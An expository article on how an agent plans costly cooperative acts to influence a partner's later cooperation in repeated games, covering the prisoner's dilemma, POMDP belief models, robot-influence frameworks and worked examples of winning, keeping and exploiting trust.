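# Planning to influence another agent's future cooperation in repeated interaction

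## Repeated games, hidden dispositions and beliefs

Agents that interact repeatedly can influence each other's later behaviour. Researchers in economics, neuroscience, robotics and machine learning have studied agents that deliberately accept a loss now because they expect it to make another agent more cooperative later. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road each post a price every morning. Both owners would earn more if both kept their prices high, but whoever undercuts the other wins most of the day's customers, and for months both have charged little more than cost. One owner considers raising her price for a week. She would lose trade every day that week, but the other owner may conclude that the price war can end and raise his price too.

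Whether the week is worth its cost depends on whether her rival is waiting for a signal or is content to take her customers for as long as she lets him. She cannot see which is true, so she has to judge from his past prices which is more likely, predict how a week of high prices would affect him, and weigh the possible gain against the certain loss. Below, the *planner* is the agent in her position, the *partner* is the other agent, human or artificial, and the partner's *disposition* is the hidden feature that governs how likely it is to cooperate now.

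### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of such a conflict is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (keep the price high) or defect (undercut). The table gives the planner's payoff first in each cell.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Planner defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the planner earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the planner earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better either way, and the same holds for the partner, so two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. For repeated play, theorists usually also require that mutual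 cooperation earn each player more than taking turns exploiting the other. These numbers meet that condition, since over two rounds each player gets 6 by cooperating and 5 by taking turns.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation studied the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not defect in every round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician John Nash replied in a short written comment that this was no evidence about how people should play a single round. He also distinguished games with a known number of rounds from games with no known end, and pointed out that cooperation can be an equilibrium in the second kind.

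### Repetition and the discount factor

To compare courses of action over many rounds, the planner has to add up payoffs that arrive at different times. This is usually done with a *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each round of delay. A stream of rewards is then worth r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …, and a steady 3 per round is worth 3/(1 − δ), or 30 when δ = 0.9. One can read δ as impatience or as the chance that there will be another round; Nash had already noted that the two are equivalent. On the second reading, δ = 0.9 means that the relationship lasts ten rounds on average.

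Suppose the partner plays GRIM, cooperating until the planner first defects and then defecting forever. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) to the planner. Defecting at once earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well whenever δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30, compared with 14 for defecting.

The *folk theorem*, a family of results, generalises the example. If the players are patient enough, almost any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce is the result of some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game, as long as each player gets more than the other could hold it down to. Constant mutual defection is still an equilibrium, however patient the players are, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but not that it will happen.

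If both players know which round is the last, both will defect in it, since there is no future cooperation to protect. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people in long games of fixed length play much as they do in open-ended ones until the last few rounds. Even a slight doubt about what kind of player the partner is can make early cooperation rational.

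So both the price war and the peace are equilibria for the petrol stations. Equilibrium analysis shows whether a pair of strategies would be stable once both players had adopted them. It is much less useful to an owner who is stuck in the price war and wonders whether she can move her rival to peace. She has to make decisions over time while predicting how her rival will respond, and there is standard mathematics for such problems.

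### Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a model of an agent that acts on a world step by step. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four things:

- a set of states, S, in which the world can be;
- a set of actions, A, from which the agent chooses;
- a transition function, T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s;
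- a reward function, R(s, a), which gives the expected immediate reward of that action in that state.

The word "Markov" marks an assumption: the current state and action settle the odds of what comes next, and the earlier history adds nothing.

A simple example is a partner who plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) draw this strategy as a two-state machine in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*. The planner can treat the machine's states, in which the partner is about to cooperate or about to defect, as the states of an MDP. The planner's current move determines the next state, because the partner will cooperate next round if the planner cooperates now and defect if it defects. The rewards come from the payoff table.

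A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, and the *value* of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward that the planner can expect from that state onward if it follows the best policy. Values satisfy the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + δ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ]

Inside the brackets, R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The sum weights the value of each possible next state s′ by its probability, and δ discounts the result because it lies one round away. The planner takes the action with the largest total.

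With δ = 0.9, a planner that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner has a value of 30 when the partner is about to cooperate. When the partner is about to defect, the planner earns 0 by cooperating, but the partner then cooperates next round, so the value is 0.9 × 30 = 27. Defecting once more before returning to cooperation would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3. Defecting once against a cooperative partner and then returning to cooperation is worth 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3, just short of 30. Because tit for tat forgives a defection and GRIM does not, a planner needs a higher δ to keep cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner. Steady cooperation is the best policy only if δ is at least 2/3. At δ = 0.5, the planner does better by defecting when the partner is about to cooperate and cooperating in the next round, then repeating the cycle.

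Like discounting, an agent's *planning horizon* limits how much the future counts. The horizon is the number of rounds ahead that the agent looks when it chooses. In *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015) model it as a cut-off beyond which rewards count for nothing. A planner that counts only the current round always defects, whatever its δ, because defecting earns 5 rather than 3 if the other agent cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects.

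### When the state is hidden

With tit for tat, the planner always knows the state because it remembers its own last move, but the petrol station owner does not always know it. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and an observation function to the four parts of an MDP. The observation function, O(s′, a, o), gives the probability that the agent sees o after action a has led to state s′. When the planner cannot observe a partner's disposition, strategy or beliefs, its model represents them as a *latent state*. Hula and colleagues, for example, treat a person's unknown preferences, such as envy and guilt, as a latent state. The observations are the partner's moves, which do not fully reveal the latent state because a wary partner sometimes cooperates and a trusting one sometimes defects. Applied to the latent state, T describes the *latent dynamics*,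 which are how the disposition shifts in response to what the planner does.

Since the planner cannot know the state, it keeps a *belief*, b, which assigns a probability b(s) to each possible state. It would be simpler to remember only the likeliest state, but a planner that is 51 per cent sure that its partner is trusting should often act differently from one that is 99 per cent sure. After each action a and observation o, the planner revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

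b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over the old states s applies the dynamics to the old belief, which gives the probability of s′ after action a, before any new evidence. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) then raises the probability of states that made the observation likely and lowers the rest. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A belief can therefore change because the world has changed or because the planner has learned something. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot starts out evenly unsure among three squares of a corridor. After two moves east in which it fails to see its goal, it assigns a probability of 74 per cent to being at the eastern end.

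The current belief sums up everything in the history that bears on the state. That allows the planner to treat the belief itself as the state of a new, fully observable MDP, with a Bellman equation of its own:

V(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) · R(s, a) + δ · Σ Pr(o | a, b) · V(b′) ]

The first sum averages the immediate reward over the states the planner thinks possible. The second is over the observations that might follow, and b′ is the belief the planner would hold after each one.

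In this equation, every act both changes the world and gathers information, and the planner weighs these effects together with the immediate reward. A week of high prices may make the rival more cooperative, and his response will also show how easily he can be influenced. The value of information can be measured because a planner that is nearly certain of the state can choose an action that suits it and so expects to earn more. The planner should run a test only if this expected improvement exceeds the reward it gives up by testing. Planning this way is hard to compute because beliefs form a continuum and the number of possible futures multiplies with every round of look-ahead. It is harder still if the partner is also forming beliefs about the planner. Before Hula and colleagues introduced a sampling method, researchers who applied such a model to a ten-round exchange between two people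 could compute plans only two rounds ahead.

### Fixed, unknown and changeable partners

A planner can use this mathematics and still rule out influence from the start, depending on what it assumes about the partner.

The crudest assumption is that the partner's behaviour is fixed, like the bias of a coin. In fictitious play, a learning rule from 1951, an agent counts the other player's past moves and chooses its best reply to those frequencies. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues consider a partner that cooperates at random a quarter of the time. Against this partner, defection earns an average of 2 per round and cooperation 0.75, so the learner rightly settles on defection. If the partner then switches to tit for tat, the learner keeps defecting and gets 1 per round, when mutual cooperation would earn 3. Because tit for tat answers each defection with another, the share of cooperative moves in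 the learner's record falls towards zero, which seems to confirm that defecting was right.

A more careful planner treats the other agent's way of playing as unknown but fixed throughout the interaction. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) calls this type-based reasoning. The planner lists several possible types, each a complete rule that gives the probabilities of the agent's next move from the history of play. It assigns each type a prior probability and updates by Bayes' rule after each move. If the list includes the true type or a similar one, a few observations are often enough to identify it. If not, the planner can become almost certain of a wrong type, because updating only compares the listed types with one another. In POMDP terms, the transition function T leaves the latent state unchanged, and only the planner's belief changes.

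A planner that assumes its partner has a fixed type still has much room for strategy. Tit for tat is a fixed type, and a planner that suspects its partner is playing it will cooperate in order to receive cooperation. The planner's actions influence the partner's next move but not the rule that produces it. A planner that assumes fixed types cannot represent a wary partner that becomes less wary because of how the planner has treated it.

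For that, T has to make changes in the partner's disposition depend on the planner's action, so that a shift from wary to trusting is more likely after the planner cooperates than after it defects. Without this assumption, taking a loss in one round cannot change the partner's disposition in later ones. The assumption also makes exploration risky. Albrecht and Stone warn that an action meant to explore another agent's behaviour may alter that behaviour in unintended ways. For example, defecting to find out whether the partner bears grudges could give it one.

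A partner's behaviour may change for reasons the planner cannot influence. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms by how they cope with shifting behaviour. Some ignore it. Others discard old observations and track recent ones, or expect the other agent to switch at random among a few known strategies. A planner built in either of these last two ways may adapt quickly, but it treats the partner's shifts as independent of its own conduct, so it has no reason to accept a loss to bring one about. The most sophisticated class in their scheme, which they call theory of mind, assumes that the other agent is also reasoning about the planner, so the planner's conduct can influence the partner's choices.

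If the partner learns, an MDP that omits this learning is not valid, because the same action in the same apparent state has different consequences from one month to the next. Modellers can fix this by including what the partner has learned so far in the latent state and how it learns in the latent dynamics. The partner's behaviour then changes according to a fixed rule, so the POMDP applies again.

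This remedy assumes that the planner knows how the other agent changes. Kaelbling and colleagues start from a complete and correct model of the world's dynamics. A robot may have such a model for a corridor, but nobody has one for a business rival. Albrecht and Stone listed modelling changing behaviour among the open problems of their field, because there is almost no limit to what another agent might do in future. The methods they review restrict the possibilities to make the task manageable. Some require the other agent's behaviour to settle eventually, some let it switch periodically among a few stable behaviours, and others give recent moves more weight than old ones.

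## What it means to influence a partner

The petrol station owner's week of high prices succeeds if her rival acts differently afterwards and she is better off as a result. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) defines influence by the same two conditions. The robot and the person each start with a baseline policy. A new robot policy is influential if the person follows a different policy when interacting with it and the robot's expected cumulative reward is higher than under its baseline. In the paper's example, an autonomous car has the task of keeping a speeding driver to a safe speed. Its baseline is to stay in the right-hand lane while the driver speeds along in the left. If the car merges into the left lane and the driver slows down, the new policy is influential.

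Other researchers have measured influence by how far people depart from their normal behaviour, or by whether they would act differently without the robot. Sagheb and colleagues add the condition about reward because not every such change in behaviour is meaningful.

### Testing the definition

Drivers may learn to push past a car that always gives way. The car would then have changed their behaviour to its own disadvantage, so its policy would not be influential under the definition. Most people would still call that influence, but the narrower sense suits a theory of planning, which concerns changes that a planner has reason to bring about.

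Whether a change helps the planner can depend on how many rounds are counted. If a tit-for-tat partner is about to defect, a planner that starts cooperating earns 0 in the first round and 3 in each later round, while one that keeps defecting earns 1 every round. The cooperating planner is behind after one round and ahead after two. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that even a discounted sum is too short-term, because a discount factor of δ in effect covers only 1/(1 − δ) rounds. They use the average reward per round over an unlimited future, which depends on where the agents' behaviour finally settles and not on any reward the planner gave up before then.

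The change may also be accidental. Suppose wholesale prices rise and the owner charges more because she would lose money on every litre at her old price. Her rival takes this as an offer of peace and raises his price too. Both conditions hold, although she did not mean to influence him. Sagheb and colleagues describe influence as "intentional change", but their formal definition does not require intent.

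*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) provides a test that could fill the gap. An agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to light the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

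Now suppose the rival were certain to raise his price even if the owner kept hers low. She would still charge more if her aim had been to cover her costs, so his response was a side effect. But if she had acted to end the price war, she would have no reason to give up a week's customers, so she intended his response. When an agent acts for two reasons, neither of which would be enough alone, Ward and colleagues apply the test to both outcomes together. The test also works for machines, because researchers can change the situation and observe whether the agent still makes the sacrifice.

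The definition doesn't consider the partner's reward, so a change can count as influence whether it helps or harms the partner. Ending the price war helps both owners, who each earn 3 per round instead of 1. Influence can also leave the partner worse off. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) had thirty people drive a simulated car while an autonomous car repeatedly merged in front of them. One version of the autonomous car's controller kept drivers unsure whether it would give way, and another behaved transparently. The unpredictable version was better at making drivers yield, but their median comfort rating was 2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5 for the transparent version. Whether such influence is manipulation is a separate question, which the discussion of extortion returns to.

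Tit for tat is harder to classify. If a planner has been defecting against such a partner and begins to cooperate, the partner switches from constant defection to constant cooperation. With δ = 0.9, the planner's expected total rises from 10 to 27. But Sagheb and colleagues write a person's policy as a function from the whole history of states and actions to the next action. Tit for tat is the same function before and after the change, so on a literal reading the planner has not influenced it.

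If "policy" means a single function from histories to actions, nobody ever influences anybody, because that function can already include all the ways a person learns, forgives or takes offence. The definition is useful only if "policy" means how the partner is set to act now, given everything that has happened so far. In that sense, the planner did change the tit-for-tat partner's policy.

### States that summarise a history

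The planner's model uses a latent state to represent how the partner is currently disposed to act. For a partner playing tit for tat, this state is only a record of the other player's last move. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) models each player as a machine whose only memory is which of a finite number of internal states it is in. An output function gives the machine's move in each state, and a transition function gives its next state based on its current state and the other player's move.

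*Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (Murase and Baek, 2019) shows how to derive such states from a table that lists a strategy's move after every possible recent history. The algorithm first groups the histories by whether the strategy cooperates or defects after them. It then repeatedly splits any group in which two histories would lead to different groups after the same move by the other players, until no group needs splitting. Histories that remain together lead to the same future behaviour, so the player need not tell them apart.

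For tit for tat, the four possible outcomes of the last round reduce to two states, which differ only in whether the other player cooperated. In a three-player game, a strategy with a table of 512 entries reduces to ten states. Murase and Baek name one of these "full trust" and another "despair". The names make the strategy much easier to follow, but the states need not correspond to feelings, because the algorithm that reduced the table used only the moves in it.

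When a planner labels its partner's latent state "wary", the label can mean simply that, given their past interactions, the partner is unlikely to cooperate next round and that certain actions would make cooperation more likely. People also have beliefs and moods, which a model may try to represent, but the planner's calculations require only that the latent state predict behaviour and that the planner know how its own actions change that state.

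### What may be hidden, and what can move

A planner that does want to model the causes of its partner's behaviour has four quantities to keep apart.

| Hidden quantity | In the price war | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | How much the rival cares about profit, or about selling more than she does | Usually treated as fixed, so the planner can only learn them |
| Belief about the planner | Whether he expects her to keep her price high if he matches it | With evidence from her conduct |
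| Current strategy | Whether he is undercutting or matching her | Quickly, in response to recent events |
| Rule of adaptation | How many weeks of high prices it takes before he matches them | Slowly, with long experience of her |

The distinction matters because the same behaviour can have different causes. The rival may undercut because he wants the largest share of the market, whatever it costs him, or because he doubts that a truce would last. A week of high prices could remove that doubt, but if he is after market share, it would benefit him for the week without changing his aim.

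A partner's behaviour may not reveal what the partner believes. In Mun and colleagues' model, a driver's belief about the robot affects the driver's actions only through their current strategy, so the robot can observe the belief's effects only indirectly. When the researchers tried to reconstruct drivers' beliefs from recorded journeys, the actions alone did not determine a unique answer. They had to add assumptions about how beliefs follow from the robot's recent merges and how strategies follow from beliefs. A planner's estimate of its partner's beliefs therefore depends partly on the evidence and partly on the model it started with.

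### The two-level model

Sagheb and colleagues arrange the quantities that move in two levels. Let sₜ be the visible state of the world in round t, such as the positions of two cars or the posted prices. Let aₜ be the planner's action and mₜ the partner's move. The model of the partner is then:

mₜ = π(sₜ, zₜ)

zₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ, mₜ, zₜ, φₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = h(sₜ, aₜ, mₜ, φₜ)

In the top line, the partner's move depends on the visible state and on its current strategy, z. The middle line gives the short-term dynamics, or how z changes in response to what both agents have just done. This change depends on the parameters φ, which might be a set of rules such as "slow down if the car merges, speed up otherwise". The bottom line gives the long-term dynamics, or how φ changes. The planner's action appears in both lower lines, so it can change the partner's strategy for the next round and how the partner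 responds in later rounds.

One of the simulated drivers illustrates these levels. The driver normally waits to see what the autonomous car does and then responds. If the car has merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters, the driver starts to act first and expects the car to respond. After a crash, the driver goes back to waiting. φ represents whether the driver is leading or following. A planner without φ could learn that merging makes this driver slow down, but it could not predict that the driver would stop slowing down if the car merged too often.

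z and φ stand for different things in different models, so comparing results requires checking their definitions. For Mun and colleagues, z is the weight a driver currently gives to making progress relative to staying safe, and φ is a number between 0 and 1 for how defensive the driver thinks the robot is. Drivers who expect the robot to give way push ahead. In a model of people crossing paths with a drone, Sagheb and colleagues let z be the person's reward function and φ the person's estimate of the drone's reward. In their model, the faster-changing variable, z, therefore represents preferences, which the table above treats as fixed.

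To choose actions, the planner combines s, z and φ into one state, x = (s, z, φ). The model predicts the partner's move, mₜ, from s and z, so the planner can substitute that prediction wherever mₜ appears. The next x then depends only on the current x and the planner's own action. This turns a problem with two decision-makers into a decision process with one, in which the partner is a part of the environment that the planner can influence only indirectly.

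The planner sees s but not z or φ, so the model is a *mixed-observability Markov decision process* (MOMDP), a POMDP in which the planner needs a belief only about the hidden part of the state. The planner updates this belief by Bayes' rule as before. The partner's moves are evidence about z, and g and h give the latent dynamics.

### Influence and its neighbours

Influencing a partner means changing how it will act in later interactions, which goes beyond predicting its behavior and responding to it. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey et al., 2020) describes an autonomous car whose goal is to slow the driver behind it before they reach heavy traffic. The car should slow gradually if it predicts that the driver will overtake when it brakes hard, but it can brake at once if it predicts that the driver will slow down too. Both are best responses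 to a strategy that the car takes as given. To influence the driver, the car would have to use earlier encounters to build trust, so that the driver is inclined to follow it by the time they meet near roadworks.

Kim and colleagues define an *active Markov game*, in which each agent has an update function that produces its next policy from its current policy and latest experience. In the usual multi-agent model, by contrast, each agent plans as if the others' policies will stay the same. The planner's actions are part of its partner's experience, so they affect the partner's later policies, although the planner cannot edit those policies directly.

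Gathering information can look a lot like influence. In Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, a robot helps a person cook without being told which dish the person has in mind. Pancakes and muffins both begin with mixing batter, so the robot learns little from watching the early steps. It therefore looks for states in which people with different goals would do different things next. It scores each state by how much the predicted actions differ between every pair of goals, and plans its own actions to bring the person to states with high scores while still making progress on the meal. The robot changes what the person does next, but Ghose and colleagues assume that the person's goal stays constant, so apart from the cooking, only the robot's belief changes. By contrast, the owner hopes that her week of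 high prices will make her rival more cooperative as well as show her what he is like.

Payment changes what the partner gains from an act. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a payment of slightly more than 2 for each cooperative move would make cooperation the partner's better choice whatever the planner did. The partner needs no new trust in the planner, except that it will pay, and will probably defect again when the payments stop.

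Announcing a commitment changes what the partner knows about the planner's future actions. If the owner signs a binding contract to match her rival's price every morning for a year, he can see that undercutting her will win him no customers, without having to infer anything about her character. Payment and commitment can both satisfy the two conditions of Sagheb and colleagues, since the partner acts differently and the planner may gain. Neither requires the partner's disposition to change. A planner that relies on such a change takes a different risk, because it gives something up first and can only estimate how much the partner's disposition has changed as a result.

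### Simpler methods as special cases

Solving the full MOMDP soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Sagheb and colleagues show that two established families of methods for influential robots are particular simplifications of the full MOMDP.

Leader-follower methods treat each encounter as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first and the other responds. They are a special case of the general model in which the partner sees the planner's whole sequence of upcoming actions, z equals that sequence, and φ is removed. Because the planner knows its own plans, nothing in the state is hidden and the MOMDP reduces to an ordinary MDP. The planner uses the partner's reward function, which it must know, to compute the partner's best response to each possible plan, then picks the plan whose response leads to the best outcome for itself. In one driving task, the robot assumes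 that the driver gains from speed but loses 100 points in a collision. The driver's best response to a car that has already moved into the lane is to slow down, so the robot merges. It expects the same response on the hundredth day as on the first, because the model carries nothing over between encounters.

Methods based on a latent strategy include a z that can change, but hold φ constant. In LILI, one such method, Xie and colleagues assume that the other agent keeps one strategy throughout an encounter and may adopt another before the next, depending on its old strategy and on what happened. A robot that maximises its reward over many encounters then has a reason to accept less reward in an early one to influence the other agent's later strategy, which no leader-and-follower method can represent.

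A further simplification removes the value of information. The planner acts on its best single estimate of the hidden variables, as if it would learn their true values at the next step whatever it did, so it has no reason to act just to learn about them. Sagheb and colleagues also derive a compromise in which the planner expects to learn these values two steps ahead. It considers how its next action will change the hidden variables, including the partner's belief about the planner, but looks no further ahead.

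Both families leave out the long-term dynamics. In user studies by Sagheb and colleagues, drivers at first yielded to a leader-and-follower robot but later learned to get past it, and the researchers suspect that this omission is why. The prisoner's dilemma shows the harm the omission can do. Suppose that δ = 0.6 and the partner plays tit for tat and is about to cooperate. Steady cooperation is worth 7.5 to the planner, while defecting and cooperating in alternate rounds is worth 7.81, so a planner that treats the partner's rule as fixed will alternate.

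But suppose the partner answers the first betrayal with a single defection, as tit for tat would, and stops cooperating for good after a second. The planner then earns 5, 0 and 5 in the first three rounds and at most 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of at most 7.34. Cooperating throughout would have earned more. A planner that included the partner's change of rule in its model would betray the partner once and cooperate from then on, earning a discounted total of 7.7.

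## When a costly cooperative act pays for itself

### The investment rule

An *investment* is an act that earns less this round than the best alternative and that the planner chooses for its effect on the partner's later behaviour. The petrol station owner's week of high prices is one. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the test for making it. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

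R(s, defect) − R(s, cooperate) ≤ δ · [ expected V after cooperating − expected V after defecting ]

The planner should perform the cooperative act when the reward it gives up now is at most δ times the rise in expected future value that the act causes. If the partner would have become cooperative anyway, the value of its cooperation appears in both terms on the right and cancels.

For a partner that is either wary or trusting, the right-hand side is a product of three numbers: δ, the amount by which the act raises the chance that the partner will be trusting next round, and the difference in value between a trusting partner and a wary one. A product is small if any of its factors is small, so the case for a costly act needs all of these premises:

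1. The partner responds, so that the act makes its later cooperation more likely.
2. The partner's cooperation is worth something to the planner.
3. The relation lasts long enough for the planner to collect.
4. No cheaper act would do the same.

The last premise comes from the "max" in the Bellman equation, because an investment has to beat every alternative and not just defection.

### Winning and keeping trust

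Suppose for now that the planner can see its partner's disposition. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma above. A wary partner cooperates with probability 0.2 and a trusting one with probability 0.9. How the planner treats the partner in one round affects the partner's disposition in the next.

| | Wary partner | Trusting partner |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's expected reward if it cooperates | 0.6 | 2.7 |
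| Planner's expected reward if it defects | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Price of cooperating | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Chance the partner is trusting next round if the planner cooperates | 0.3 | 1 |
| Chance the partner is trusting next round if the planner defects | 0 | 0.5 |

The planner is better off with a trusting partner by G = V(trusting) − V(wary). Cooperating with a wary partner raises the chance of trust by 0.3, so it is worthwhile if 1.2 ≤ δ × 0.3 × G, or δG ≥ 4. Cooperating with a trusting partner raises that chance by 0.5, so it is worthwhile if 1.9 ≤ δ × 0.5 × G, or δG ≥ 3.8.

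Winning a wary partner's trust takes 1/0.3 = 3⅓ attempts on average, and each attempt gives up 1.2 in payoff, for a total of 4. Keeping trust gives up 1.9 a round and prevents a loss of trust half the time, so the total is 3.8 for each loss prevented. In this example, keeping trust therefore requires giving up slightly less than winning it.

G depends on what the planner intends to do later, so each plan needs its own calculation.

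If the planner always cooperates, it earns 2.1 more this round with a trusting partner than with a wary one. A wary partner is still wary next round with probability 0.7, in which case the difference persists. So G = 2.1 + 0.7δG, which gives G = 2.1/(1 − 0.7δ). Substituting this into δG ≥ 4 gives δ ≥ 4/4.9, or about 0.816.

If the planner *keeps trust but does not build it*, it earns 2.7 a round forever when the partner starts out trusting and 1.8 when the partner starts out wary, so G = 0.9/(1 − δ). This plan is best when δG is between 3.8 and 4, which means δ is between about 0.809 and 0.816.

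*Always defect.* Here G = 2.8/(1 − 0.5δ), and δG stays below 3.8 as long as δ is below about 0.809.

Within the narrow middle band, the partner's initial trust determines how the relationship turns out in the long run. Two equally patient planners will have permanently different relations with their partners if one partner starts out trusting and the other, otherwise identical, starts out wary.

At δ = 0.9 the planner should always cooperate. This is worth 21.3, compared with 18 for constant defection, if the partner starts out wary, and 27, compared with 23.1, if the partner starts out trusting. With a wary partner, however, the cooperating planner's undiscounted total is on average 1.9 below a constant defector's after three rounds and does not overtake it until the eighth.

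### When trust is cheap to replace

If cooperation turns a wary partner trusting with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3, cooperating with a wary partner becomes worthwhile when δG exceeds 2.4, down from 4. Cooperating with a trusting partner is still worthwhile only when δG exceeds 3.8. If δG lies between 2.4 and 3.8, the planner should therefore cooperate with a wary partner until it becomes trusting, then defect until it becomes wary again.

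Under this plan, the partner has an even chance of being trusting next round, whatever its current disposition. Expected rewards after this round are therefore the same in both cases, and G is just the difference in this round's reward, 4.6 − 0.6 = 4. The condition 2.4 ≤ 4δ ≤ 3.8 then holds for every δ from 0.6 to 0.95. Below that range the planner always defects, and above it the planner always cooperates.

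| Value at δ = 0.9 | Starting wary | Starting trusting |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 23.2 | 27.0 |
| Win trust, then exploit it | 24.0 | 28.0 |
| Always defect | 18.0 | 23.1 |

A planner has two reasons to treat an easily won partner this way. It gives up little to regain lost trust, and it loses less from the partner's wariness because the wariness is brief. With steady cooperation at δ = 0.9, G falls from 5.7 to 3.8 when the partner becomes easier to win over. After discounting, G is then less than what the planner gives up to keep trust.

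The planner gains from exploiting its partner early on, but over the long run it averages 2.6 a round that way and would average 2.7 by cooperating steadily, so a sufficiently patient planner goes back to cooperation. Exploitation hurts the partner much more, lowering its average from 3.2 a round to 2.35 if its payoffs come from the same table.

Tit for tat is an extreme case because a single cooperative move always makes it cooperate in the next round. That move lowers the planner's immediate payoff by 1, while keeping tit for tat cooperative lowers the payoff by 2. The planner therefore does best by alternating between cooperation and defection when δ is between 1/4 and 2/3. The upper limit is the threshold for steady cooperation found earlier.

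A partner could protect itself by being slower to trust. In the example, exploitation is never the best plan if cooperation wins over a wary partner with a probability below about 0.32. Alternatively, the partner could stay easy to win over but turn wary more readily after a defection. If a defection turned it wary with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, steady cooperation would be the planner's best plan once δ reached about 0.73, instead of 0.95. Partners that learn face a similar danger of exploitation.

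### Whether the partner responds, and what that is worth

The example assumes that a cooperative act makes the partner more likely to cooperate later. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested how five commercial language models respond to the players around them. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a known probability. In some games, a single model played with five scripted partners that always contributed the same amount.

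Four of the models did respond to their partners, whose type accounted for between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in what the models gave. But they often gave less to more generous partners. GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 20 units when playing with copies of itself and 4.5 when its partners always gave the maximum. Qwen3-235B gave about 20 units with partners that always gave the maximum and 30 with partners that gave nothing. A planner that gave generously to encourage either model to cooperate would have received less cooperation in return.

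This is partly due to the game. Once other players have filled the pool, any further contribution is wasted, so a player with generous partners has good reason to give less. A partner in a prisoner's dilemma has no such reason, so these models may not respond to generosity with defection there. Still, the result shows that a planner has to check whether generosity makes a partner more or less cooperative, as well as by how much.

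Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six language models from 2024 and 2025 play four social dilemmas and told them to maximise their own points. When the models met a new partner each round and could see its record, they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. They defected against 80 to 100 per cent of those that had just defected. Defecting therefore clearly reduced a model's chance of cooperation from its next partner, but a planner that had given up points to earn a good record would have gained little from it.

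Influencing a partner to cooperate may not be worthwhile even if the partner responds as hoped. Huynh and colleagues also ran their game with no risk of catastrophe, so contributions protected nothing. Four of the five models still contributed about as much as usual. An agent that made a sacrifice to bring about that cooperation would have gained nothing from it.

More generally, how often the partner cooperates is a poor measure of a plan's success. In the two-disposition example with the original numbers and δ = 0.7, always cooperating with a wary partner eventually raises the partner's rate of cooperation from 20 to 90 per cent, but this plan is worth 4.9 to the planner, while always defecting is worth 6. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) finds a similar gap for an institution that rewards cooperators or punishes defectors in a population. The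 incentives that produce the most cooperation, or produce it at the lowest cost, differ systematically from those that maximise the population's total payoff minus the institution's spending.

### How long the relation must last

In the original example, a planner that never intends to betray its partner needs eight rounds to come out ahead, while one that does intend to can do so in three. If the planner knows the number of rounds and the partner's rule of response, and does not discount future payoffs, it can find its best plan by working backwards from the last round. That plan is to defect in the last two rounds and cooperate in all earlier rounds, whatever the partner's disposition. With three rounds left and a wary partner, cooperating is worth 5.46 and defecting 5.40.

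This differs from the earlier argument that cooperation unravels from a known last round, because the partner here follows its rule and does not foresee the ending. In a short interaction, much of the planner's gain from a costly cooperative act comes from betraying the partner at the end. A longer interaction gives the planner more time to earn that gain by cooperating.

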